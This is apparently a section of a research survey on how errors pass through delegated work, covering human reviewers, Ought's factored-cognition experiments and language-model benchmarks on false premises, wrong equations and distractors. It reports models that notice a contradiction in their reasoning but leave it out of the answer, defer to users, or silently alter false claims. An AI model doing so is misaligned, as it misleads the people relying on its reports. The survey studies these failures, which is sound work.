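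Reviewers' knowledge of the subject also affects which errors they find. In accounting firms, a senior auditor often reviews the work first and a manager reviews it again. *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (Ramsay, 1994) found that managers were better at detecting conceptual errors, such as a wrong judgement about what the evidence supports, while seniors were better at detecting mechanical errors, such as figures that do not agree. *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) found that auditors given cases from the industry they specialised in and from another industry detected more errors in the familiar one.

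General experience helps less. Across all 74 people in Basili and Selby's experiment, years of professional experience correlated only slightly (0.22) with the number of faults found. Panko reports a study in which qualified accountants found slightly more spreadsheet errors than business students. Experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones, but they inspected faster.

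The evidence on how time affects error detection is unclear. Basili and Selby found no relation between how long people searched and how many faults they found. But their reviewers decided for themselves when to stop, and good reviewers may finish sooner, so this does not show that a tight deadline is harmless. Panko reproduces a table from a 1983 handbook on human error, with estimates of how much stress raises a worker's usual error rate. For a skilled worker under moderately high stress, the rate doubles on tasks with a fixed procedure and rises fivefold on tasks that require diagnosis, as inspection usually does. The factors for beginners are twice as large. These estimates cover errors of all kinds and were not derived from planted errors. In the same table, the error rate also doubles when stress is very low, which may be relevant to a reviewer who checks one correct answer after another.

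### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly with pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a tool among overlapping images of other objects, a task similar to screening luggage with X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

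People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. They also seem to demand more evidence before they report a target. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that false alarms fell as misses rose, as expected if people had become more reluctant to say yes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, proposed a simpler explanation, that people get so used to pressing the "no" key that they press it before they can stop themselves. When participants could correct their last response, the rise in misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that it persisted in some harder searches even when people could correct themselves, so hasty key presses are only part of the explanation.

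If the effect carries over to subanswers, the parent's detection rate *d* in the formula for accepted errors falls as the child becomes more reliable. At the rates from the 2005 experiment, a screener who sees 1,000 pictures would miss 35 of 500 tools if half the pictures contained one, but 3 of 10 if one in a hundred did. A better child still leaves fewer errors in total, but the check removes a smaller share of them. Someone who measures a reviewer's detection rate on a set in which half the items are wrong, as in most of the formats that Lim and colleagues used, may therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will do with a child that is wrong one time in a hundred. The visual experiments don't show by how much, since checking an argument is very different from scanning a picture.

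### Planted errors and natural ones

Most planted errors are closer together than natural ones. According to Panko, developers leave errors in 2 to 5 percent of spreadsheet formulas, whereas the papers in the *BMJ* trial each had 14 planted flaws, some serious and some minor. A referee who has found three flaws may reasonably decide the paper is hopeless and stop, but in real work the first error might be the only one.

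A planted error is also usually isolated. The experimenter changes one part of a correct piece of work, so the rest may contradict the change. Natural errors often come from a misunderstanding, and later work can be consistent with it. If the child in the warehouse believes that a crate holds ten bottles, it will report 400, and any other figures it calculates from the crates will fit that number, so a reviewer who compares the figures with one another will find nothing wrong.

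This suggests that reviewers should do worse with natural errors, and there is some evidence of that in peer review. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials, a smaller share than referees found of the major planted errors in the *BMJ* trial. But failing to report a detail is a different kind of flaw from using a biased method, and a referee may notice a missing detail and consider it too trivial to mention.

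In Basili and Selby's experiment, at least, the share of faults that professionals found depended more on which program they were reviewing than on whether somebody had planted the faults. Two of the programs contained only faults that programmers had made during development. The professionals found about 75 percent of the faults in one of these, a set of routines for handling lists, but only about 28 percent in the other, which maintained a database. They found about 47 percent in the text-formatting program, which had both natural and planted faults.

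## Human workers who see only part of a problem

The reviewers who searched for planted errors could read the whole program, paper or spreadsheet, but when a task is divided, there may be nobody who sees all of it. Ought (2018) wanted to learn whether people can still answer hard questions when each of them works on a small piece without seeing the whole problem. It called this idea factored cognition. Ought's long-term aim was to divide such work among AI systems, but its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that the systems of the time could not do open-ended reasoning, so the group mostly experimented with people.

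### Ten minutes each

In late 2018 Ben Goldhaber ran relay experiments for Ought, in which volunteers took turns at mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed the notes and code to the next player. Ought (2018) counted 281 turns on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in total, and the players solved four of the puzzles.

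Some players introduced bugs, and Ought found that the others struggled to be confident that a stranger's code had none. In the longest relay, 41 players worked on a puzzle about numbers that contain all ten digits. One line failed to record a number's first digit, and it was still in the code when the last player finished. This bug probably contributed to the relay's failure, since players had little chance of understanding such a large program and finding the faulty line in ten minutes.

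Dead ends also take up time. One player recalled ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and that sometimes took a whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The next player can do such a job without understanding the whole puzzle, but a player who doesn't understand the puzzle can't tell whether the job is worth doing.

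Ought did not measure how many bugs players inherited or what share of those bugs they noticed. The relays also don't show how much harm came from dividing the puzzles, because some volunteers could not have solved them alone. Players found it helpful to write tests for the subproblems, but Ought did not compare relays with and without such tests.

An older paper, *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010), did compare people who inherited work with people who started from nothing. Its participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one task, describing a picture, workers who saw the best description so far produced slightly better final descriptions than those who started from nothing (7.9 against 7.4 out of 10), mainly because theirs were longer. They kept some of the existing text in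 83 percent of cases and started again in the rest.

The workers also transcribed blurred text, a task with a right answer. Seeing earlier guesses did not make the transcriptions significantly more accurate, and wrong guesses sometimes misled later workers, especially if the guesses made sense together. In one passage about killer whales, the workers got almost every word right but ended up with "beautiful" where the original had "smooth". "Beautiful" fits the sentence at least as well, so a later worker had little reason to doubt it.

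### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought also divided reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, into trees of subquestions. Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took a group at least an hour or two. Ought therefore switched in 2019 from dividing up the answering of questions to dividing up the judging of answers, which is often easier.

In the first version of Ought's experiment, a judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between two answers to a question about a music review. One answer came from an honest expert and the other from an expert who was trying to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six further questions. Both experts answered each one, and another judge decided which answer to believe. One of the resulting trees of questions ran for over two months and used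 195 assignments without reaching a verdict. Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, and it found that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question and chose the wrong answer. It began giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote, so that one person's mistake would not decide the result.

In the simpler film-review experiment of January 2020, each judge rated a single step of an argument. The second expert could oppose each argument only by quoting the review. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims. Others saw one subclaim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of opposing ones. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

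The judges could not have relied on what they already knew, because their median estimate without an argument was 50 percent for both true and false claims. With the arguments, they rejected most of the false claims under both of Ought's pooling rules, but also at least half of the true ones. False alarms add up when every step has to pass. If a sound step passes 90 percent of the time and the steps are independent, a true claim with four such steps passes only 66 percent of the time.

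It is also unclear whether dividing the arguments helped. Ought tested a version without subclaims, in which judges saw only the main claim and some quotations. With pooling rules chosen to let few false claims through, the judges accepted nine true claims and two false ones without subclaims, and ten true claims and one false one with them.

Ought then examined the nine false claims that had passed under the more lenient rule. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement was spreading around the world even though China had banned the film. According to the subclaims, the film made political statements and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The mistake was in inferring the claim from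 the subclaims, and the second expert could not point it out because no quotation from the review showed it.

The judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average rating was above 50 percent, even where the expert considered the claim false.

True claims failed for different reasons. The same rule rejected twelve of them, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of these rejections. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small argument. For example, one reviewer conveyed a good opinion of a film through a long account of its heroine's miserable days, and a judge could not have learned much about the film's quality from any single sentence in that account.

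This experiment measured whether the group as a whole rejected false claims. It could not directly show whether judges would doubt a false subclaim, because those judging a main claim were told to accept its subclaims. Even the group results are weak, because the experts worked for Ought and knew its goals, and many judges rated several steps of the same argument, which may have given them context they were not supposed to have.

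*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, commented that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive". He noted that Ought had talked about doing more but did not seem to have published further updates, and asked what this implied for plans to align AI by dividing up thinking. Someone later asked jungofthewon, Ought's chief operating officer, whether anybody was still researching factored cognition. The reply was "Outside of Elicit, not sure". Elicit is Ought's own AI research assistant.

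Later experiments with human judges have mostly used debate, in which one judge sees the arguments on both sides instead of a single step. The results are mixed. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that debate did not help judges who saw arguments and short excerpts but not the full passage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before a debate to 57.6 percent after it. Neither experiment tested how a judge treats a wrong verdict from another judge.

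### Right on its own, wrong in context

A worker who sees only one piece may judge it correctly and still misjudge how it fits into the whole. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) gives an example from a short story about two police officers at a fire. The officers disagree about whether a man they left behind was already dead, because one remembers his skin as warm and the other as cold. In an earlier scene, the officer who remembers warm skin rolls a burning man in the snow to put out the flames, then slaps snow on him to cool his burns. The snow made the officer's hands so cold that a dead body felt warm to him. Someone who reads only the scene with the snow has no reason to think that it matters later.

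Verroios and Bernstein had workers rate how important each passage of a story was. Workers who saw only a few passages did much worse than those who read everything. A third group received summaries of the larger parts of the story, which other workers had written from summaries of the smaller parts. This group did nearly as well as those who had read the whole story, so a little context can make up for most of the disadvantage of seeing only part of it. But these summaries are intermediate answers too, and the experiment tested how well workers rated passages, not whether they would notice a wrong summary.

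Groups can also produce a coherent result when no member sees the whole. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes a Carnegie Mellon University system in which non-experts researched and wrote reports in small pieces while a program organised the information. But a coherent report can still contain errors, particularly if its parts repeat the same one.

### Paying to see the original

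Economists have studied inherited errors in games where players take turns. *Error Cascades in Observational Learning* describes an experiment in which three players guessed, one after another, the total number of coins they held. A player was more likely to make a mistake if the earlier players were more likely to have made one.

In *Organizational Design and Error Propagation*, Breitmoser, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains and let some workers pay to check what they had received. The first of nine workers saw a random string of 12 characters and had 20 seconds to copy it. Each later worker copied the previous worker's version. Before copying, each worker estimated the chance that the string they had received matched the original.

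The 252 participants, at Wuhan University in China, were split evenly among four versions of the game. In two versions, workers could earn 50 yuan (about $7) if their own copy matched the original. In the other two, they could earn it only if the ninth copy matched. In one version of each kind, workers could also pay to see the original, for 3 yuan in half the rounds and 15 yuan in the other half.

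In theory, a worker who is paid for their own copy should weigh the price against the risk. If *q* is the chance that the string they received is right, and they copy correctly 95 percent of the time, it is worth paying a price *c* when

*c* < (1 − *q*) × 0.95 × 50.

For someone who is neutral about risk, it is therefore worth paying 3 yuan if *q* is below about 94 percent, and 15 yuan if *q* is below about 68 percent.

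The theory also predicts that people will put in less effort when they doubt what they received, because a careful copy of a wrong string earns nothing. Workers paid for the ninth copy also depend on everyone after them. If the other eight copy correctly 95 percent of the time, the first worker's best level of effort gives only 63 percent accuracy. If the others reason the same way, that accuracy falls to about 2 percent. When checking is available, the most efficient outcome in theory is for only the last worker to buy the original and for nobody else to make an effort.

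| Payment depended on | Original for sale | Workers copied what they received correctly | Ninth copy matched the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth copy | No | 94.0% | 60.7% |
| Own copy | No | 96.0% | 68.3% |
| Ninth copy | Yes | 95.7% | 85.7% |
| Own copy | Yes | 96.6% | 88.5% |

Workers made about the same effort in every version and at every position. Without checking, small errors built up much as they would if nobody repaired any. Nine workers who each copy correctly 94 percent of the time would deliver the original string 57 percent of the time, close to the 60.7 percent in the table. These versions come closest to measuring acceptance, but workers who suspected an error could not look up the right string, so copying a wrong string faithfully does not show that they missed the error.

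Being able to check the original made a large difference, although workers bought it in only 14 percent of turns when their pay depended on the ninth copy and 17 percent when it depended on their own. A single purchase removes all earlier errors if the buyer copies the original correctly. How workers were paid mattered less, and the effect on the ninth copy was too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

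Workers bought the original more often late in the chain, where errors were more likely, but they were barely better than chance at telling which strings were wrong. The figures below are for the ninth worker and are calculated from the percentages that Breitmoser and colleagues report.

| Payment depended on | Bought when the string was wrong | Bought when the string was right |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth copy | 17 of 41 (41%) | 82 of 211 (39%) |
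| Own copy | 11 of 31 (35%) | 71 of 221 (32%) |

If a purchase counts as a sign of doubt, the detection rate and the false alarm rate are almost equal, as they are for a parent who cannot notice errors. This is expected with random strings. Workers might notice a missing special character, because every original had one in the sixth and twelfth places, but a wrong letter looks just like a right one. The purchases still helped because buyers saw the original whether or not they were right to suspect an error.

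Workers also checked less than their own estimates justified. Those who were paid for their own copy and could check were, on average, 91 percent sure that the string was right by the third position and 78 percent sure by the ninth. By the rule above, a typical worker from the third position onward should have paid 3 yuan to see the original, but across all positions workers bought it in only 22 percent of turns at that price. Breitmoser and colleagues calculate that not buying the original when the string was wrong cost participants about 8.6 percent of their average earnings, while unnecessary purchases cost 2.4 percent.

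Workers also usually copied a string they doubted as carefully as one they trusted, which Breitmoser and colleagues call "belief negligence". In their statistical model, a worker's stated estimate had essentially no influence on effort, and people behaved as if the string they had received was about as reliable as their own copying. This prevented the collapse the theory had predicted for the chains.

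## Questions with false premises put to language models

The simplest way to give a language model an error is to put it in the question, as Erickson and Mattson did with Moses. Suppose a user asks for a summary of Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity. Einstein won the prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. A model may write the summary as requested, even if it answers correctly when asked what the prize was for.

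*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, including the one in the Einstein request. The models received each false claim both on its own and inside a task that added some background (such as "I am a graduate student writing my thesis"), an output format and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 percent of the claims when they appeared alone, but only 10.0 percent when they appeared inside a task. The rate fell from 99.0 to 68.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 98.7 to 79.7 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus.

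These figures probably overstate the problem. A model that doesn't correct a claim after being told not to comment is partly following instructions. Each claim also appeared in up to ten versions of the task, and Chen and colleagues seem to count a claim as accepted if the model complied with any of them. Even so, a drop from 96 to 10 percent is hard to explain by ignorance, since the same model had just corrected the same claims.

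### From general knowledge to broken mathematics

The first test sets used questions about general knowledge. CREPE and (QA)², both from 2022, collected questions that people had really asked, while the questions in FalseQA (2023) were written for the test. CREPE's questions come from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise, according to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026). A model that accepts such a premise may lack the knowledge to reject it. This explanation is less likely for mathematical problems, because a model can often find the error from the problem alone.

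Researchers make flawed problems in several ways. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) removes a piece of a sound problem, so that a model might learn that a bicycle is travelling but not how fast. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) uses a language model to add conditions that contradict the rest of the problem, and its final test set was checked by hand. *Soohak* (2026) uses problems with unintentional errors. Its organisers asked mathematicians for very difficult problems, rejected some because of logical flaws or missing assumptions, and kept a selection of the rejects as a test. A model passes only if it indicates that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, and a refusal that ignores the mathematics counts as a failure. The problems came from 38 professors, 25 doctoral students and postdocs, and five medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, according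 to The Decoder's *Math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*.

Models also fail on much easier material. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) covers nonsensical school problems, such as one that describes a ship's cargo and asks for the captain's age. OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 standard problems in each of five attempts, but it also answered 29 percent of the nonsensical ones as if they could be solved. Together, five models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5 declined to answer nonsensical problems about a third of the time, mostly when the question obviously had nothing to do with the numbers.

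Li, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of different flaws in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*. They tested 15 models on 1,200 flawed problems. In one, 10 percent of a library's books are in German according to one sentence and 20 percent according to another. They gave the models each problem twice, once with an instruction to check the premises for errors and once without. Without the instruction, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, flagged 40.5 percent of the flaws, GPT-4o flagged 11.0 percent and o4-mini 4.0 percent. With the instruction, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 68.8 percent, GPT-4o 57.4 percent and o4-mini 74.2 percent.

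Models were best at noticing direct contradictions like the one in the library. They were worst at noticing a wrong step in a half-finished solution they had to complete. This task is the closest to that of a parent that receives a wrong subanswer. Models also noticed fewer flaws in more difficult mathematics. DeepSeek-V3 flagged about 48 percent of the flaws in school-level problems and 29 percent in the most difficult ones.

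### Proofs of false theorems

A request for a proof puts more pressure on a model, because it implies that a proof exists. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, had a language model turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible false theorems. An Olympiad medallist then improved the wording and discarded unsuitable theorems. One original problem gives the six corners of a hexagon and asks for the difference between its largest and smallest possible areas. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong. GPT-5 offered a proof for 28.5 percent of the 501 false theorems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro for 33.1 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1 percent.

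Those models are now about a year old or more. The best source on current ones is *Beyond Benchmarks* by Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), who run a monthly test called BrokenArXiv. Models are asked to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. Until the summer of 2026, a language model produced the false claims by altering true results. Since August, the claims have come from earlier mathematics, such as conjectures that turned out to be false, so the errors are now natural ones.

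A response earns three points if it identifies the claim as false, two if it admits that it has no proof or openly changes the claim, one if it changes the claim without saying so, and none if it presents a proof. A model that always answered "I could not prove this" would therefore score 66.7 percent. The last column of the table gives scores on a companion test of ordinary research questions.

| Model | False claims, August | September | October | Ordinary questions, October |
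|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 38.3% |

The best models have improved a great deal. In August, neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ever claimed to have proved a false statement. GPT-6 Astra identified the statement as false in only 77 of its 168 responses, and in the other 91 it reported that it could not find a proof. Those reports are still useful to the reader, because they keep the error from being passed on.

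Mathematical ability does not guarantee this honesty. Gemini 4 Argon did slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 on ordinary questions in October, but scored about half as high on false claims. It also did worse on false claims than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much weaker at mathematics.

### Wrong equations from the user

When a question has a false premise, the error is part of the problem itself. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead left the problem intact and added wrong equations, as if a student had asked for help and included some faulty working. This is closer to delegated work, because the model has everything it needs to ignore the equations and solve the problem itself.

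Feng and colleagues took 400 questions from standard collections of mathematics problems. GPT-4 wrote correct equations relevant to each question, and GPT-4o-mini then introduced errors typical of people, by changing a number, using the wrong operation or swapping quantities. The researchers scored each model only on questions it had already answered correctly without the equations. The first column below is still under 100 percent because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question.

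| Model | No wrong equations | Wrong equations | Wrong equations, told to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3% | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.4% | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |

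Accuracy fell by between 12 and 51 percentage points. All eight models are old and most are small, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. Without any instruction, the models tried to correct the wrong equations in 14.5 percent of cases and got the correction right in 9.75 percent. They followed the equations in 41.75 percent, and in at least 43 percent they neither followed nor corrected them.

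When the prompt told them to correct any wrong information, the models made the right correction in 48.25 percent of cases. In another 34.75 percent, their corrections left some errors in place or added new ones, and in 17 percent they corrected nothing. The instruction raised the smallest Llama model's correction rate from 2.25 percent to 51.5 percent, but nearly all of the new corrections were wrong, and its accuracy dropped further.

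Feng and colleagues then tested when a correction helps most. They replaced steps in the reasoning of the three smallest Llama models with their own text. When the first step stated the right equation, accuracy rose from 41 to about 47 percent for the smallest model, from 38 to about 71 percent for the next and from 38 to about 77 percent for the largest of the three. When the first step contained a wrong correction or none, the two larger models gained much less and the smallest model's accuracy fell.

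The same accurate correction helped less the later it came. It worked best in the first tenth of the reasoning, and for the smallest model a correction after that point could be worse than none. Feng and colleagues suggest that wrong information builds up and becomes hard to undo. In the warehouse example, a parent that replaces 460 with 480 before it adds anything only has to change that number. If it has already written that there are 520 bottles and worked out how many labels to order, it has to find and redo both results.

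They used this finding to train GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrects the error. Together with the instruction, the training raised the model's accuracy with wrong equations to 95.7 percent, only 0.03 percent below its accuracy without them. The gap is this small partly because the training and the instruction also lowered accuracy without wrong equations, from 98.0 to 95.7 percent.

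### Ignorance, failure to check and deference

A model may accept a false premise because it lacks the information to recognise the error, because it has the information but does not check the premise against it, or because it defers to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The cause matters to anyone who delegates work to a model, since telling it to check does not help if it cannot recognise the error.

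Models offer proofs of false theorems partly because they cannot solve the original problems. Petrov and colleagues tested models on proof problems altered to be false. GPT-5 offered false proofs for 20.8 percent of the altered problems when it could solve the original and 47.2 percent when it could not. Nearly all the other models also did worse when they could not solve the original.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested for ignorance more directly, using the March 2026 edition of their false claims and the true statements they came from. They told three models that a statement might be false and asked them to classify it. GLM 5.1 recognised 49.1 percent of the false statements and Step 3.5 Flash 41.1 percent, no better than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 60.7 percent, but had scored only 13.8 percent on the same statements when the prompt asked for a proof. Random guessing would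 also have beaten 13.8 percent, so the gap between Gemini's scores overstates its ability to recognise false statements, but it did have some ability that it failed to use in the proof task.

Ignorance cannot explain much of what Feng and colleagues found, because their models had already solved the same questions. Nor can it explain the results of Li and colleagues, whose models flagged far more flaws after a single instruction. Those results suggest that models often do not check for errors unless told to. But a model can also find an error and leave it out of its answer. In one of Li and colleagues' problems, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, but the amount she uses is also given as 182 yards, which is half a skein. DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction in its chain of thought and returned to it repeatedly. It then used the 182 yards and gave a final answer that did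 not mention the contradiction.

Models often seem to notice a flaw without reporting it. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 2.7 times as much for flawed problems as for sound ones, and o4-mini wrote more than twice as much, even though o4-mini flagged only 4 percent of the flaws overall. When the instruction gave DeepSeek-R1 a reason to report the flaw, its responses were almost as short as for sound problems. The flaws a model doesn't flag therefore include some it noticed as well as those it missed.

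Chen and colleagues looked for a similar gap inside Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose internal activity they could record. They took 134 claims that the model corrected on their own but accepted inside a task, and measured how improbable the words of each claim were to the model in both settings. The two sets of measurements agreed closely (a correlation of 0.96), so the task had not made the words more predictable to the model. They conclude that the model registers the error but does not act on it. This evidence is suggestive, but there were no true claims for comparison, so some of the improbability could come from unusual names or wording.

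An experiment demonstrates deference only if the user's apparent belief changes the model's answer. Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to prove the true opposite of each false theorem, and it tried to in 97.7 percent of cases. This shows that the model has no firm belief in the false theorems. Petrov and colleagues also regard it as clear evidence of sycophancy, since the model argues for whichever side the prompt requests, but a model that follows instructions and cannot tell which side is true would do the same. Weaker models also accepted more of the false theorems when the conversation made it look as if they had written the theorems themselves, which deference to a user does not explain.

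Feng and colleagues also told models to follow everything the user wrote. Accuracy was similar to that without any instruction, so Feng and colleagues infer that models treat a user's equations as instructions by default. However, with this instruction the models followed the wrong equations in only 37.75 percent of cases, slightly less often than without it, so the similar accuracy may mean that the instruction had little effect.

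*SemVerBench* (2026) gives some evidence that models do not simply defer to users. It tests whether models understand the rules that decide which versions of a software package are acceptable. In one experiment, the prompt for each of 61 difficult questions included a hesitant suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is...". Correct suggestions raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from 67 to 97 percent, but wrong ones typically changed no more than two of a model's answers. A model that simply deferred would have followed the wrong suggestions too. Unlike the false theorems, though, these suggestions were tentative and the answers were easy to check.

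Deference probably matters most when a model cannot easily settle the question itself. That would fit the higher rate of false proofs on problems models could not solve, and would explain why two models of similar ability, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, can differ so much in how often they admit they have no proof.

### What it costs to tell a model to check

Telling models to check the premises usually helps them detect false ones. All 15 models that Li and colleagues tested flagged more flaws with this instruction. A similar instruction reduced the share of false theorems that DeepSeek-V3.1 tried to prove from 70 to about 36 percent, and for Qwen3-4B from 55.5 to 43.7 percent. On the 134 claims from Chen and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to check facts raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate from zero to 20.5 percent but did not change Llama-3.1-8B's.

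Li and colleagues gave the instruction only with flawed problems, so their results cannot show how often it would make a model object to a sound one. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions from CREPE with a false premise and 120 without, and looked for explicit objections. With an ordinary prompt, the model objected to none of the 240 questions. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74 percent of the false premises and 57 percent of the sound questions. In one case it wrongly objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76 percent of the false premises and 78 percent of the sound questions, so its objections did not help identify which premises were false.

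If a quarter of the questions had a false premise, as in CREPE, about 70 percent of Llama's objections would be false alarms. Even when Llama was right to object, it often misidentified the error. An automatic check confirmed its correction for only 47 percent of the questions with a false premise.

Wagner reduced the false alarms with a probe, a simple classifier that he trained to estimate from the model's internal activity whether a premise was false. He gave the model the instruction only when the probe flagged a question. With this setup, the model objected to 42 percent of the false premises and 14 percent of the sound questions, so at the same mix of questions about half of its objections would be justified. This suggests that the model's internal activity contained information about the premises that the model could not use when the prompt just asked it to check.

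Both of Wagner's models are small, and he does not claim that the pattern holds for much larger ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it had to classify research claims, rejecting 61 percent of the false ones and 19 percent of the true ones. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4o-mini to correct errors lowered its accuracy on questions without wrong equations only from 98.0 to 96.1 percent. But accuracy can understate false alarms, because a model can object to something correct and still reach the right answer.

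## Irrelevant and misleading content in arithmetic and multi-step questions

A worker can go wrong even if everything it receives is true. Suppose the parent in the warehouse gets the right number of bottles in the crates, along with a note that 200 bottles left the building last month. The note doesn't affect the current count, so a parent that subtracts the 200 will report the wrong total. The note is a distractor, which means content that is irrelevant to the question, or relevant only to a slightly different one, and can lead to a wrong answer. Handling a distractor ought to be easier than handling a false premise, because the model only has to leave it out, not doubt what it reads, and the question indicates what is relevant.

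### An extra sentence in a school problem

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to ordinary school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father, which doesn't affect the answer. The researchers built these sentences from templates to vary whether a sentence fitted the topic, whether it named someone from the problem and whether its number was of a plausible size.

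The models consistently solved no more than 18 percent of the problems they could solve in their original form. A problem counted as consistently solved only if the model answered it correctly with every kind of irrelevant sentence, so one mistake among its many versions was enough to fail. Models did better when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, and when Shi and colleagues sampled several answers to the same problem and took the most common one.

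In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the extra content harder to dismiss. Their "no-op" test, named after a computer instruction that does nothing, adds a clause that seems to matter but doesn't. In the warehouse example, the clause might be that five of the bottles are slightly smaller than the rest, and a model that subtracted five would get the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percent, and it fell substantially for every leading model they tested. Giving the models worked examples with similar irrelevant clauses did not help much.

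Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. But they also suggest that the problems in the training data may have contained only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on such problems would tend to use every number, as a pupil might after years of textbook exercises. This habit is a problem in delegated work, where reports often contain more than the parent needs, but a model that has it may still be able to reason. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

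### Counting the distractors

Both of these tests add a single sentence or clause. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that lets researchers set the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately.

A program first generates a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It picks out the path of quantities that leads to the answer, then attaches extra quantities outside it. These may depend on quantities in the solution, but nothing in the solution depends on them, so the answer stays the same. Finally, the program turns each relation into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

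In one of the resulting problems, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, which makes 4, and Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. There are two distractors. One gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus, and the other defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities in the solution. (The answer would normally be 16, but the test keeps numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5, which is 1.)

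The program has the path, so it can check a model's written steps as well as its answer. The strictest measure requires every equation to be correct. On problems with five reasoning steps, xAI's Grok-3-Beta met this standard 43 percent of the time with one distractor and 19 percent with fifteen. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26 to 2 percent. The share of correct final answers fell less. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the worked examples in the prompt, which taught the models the expected format. Luck may also have contributed, since there were only five possible answers and a random guess would be right a fifth of the time.

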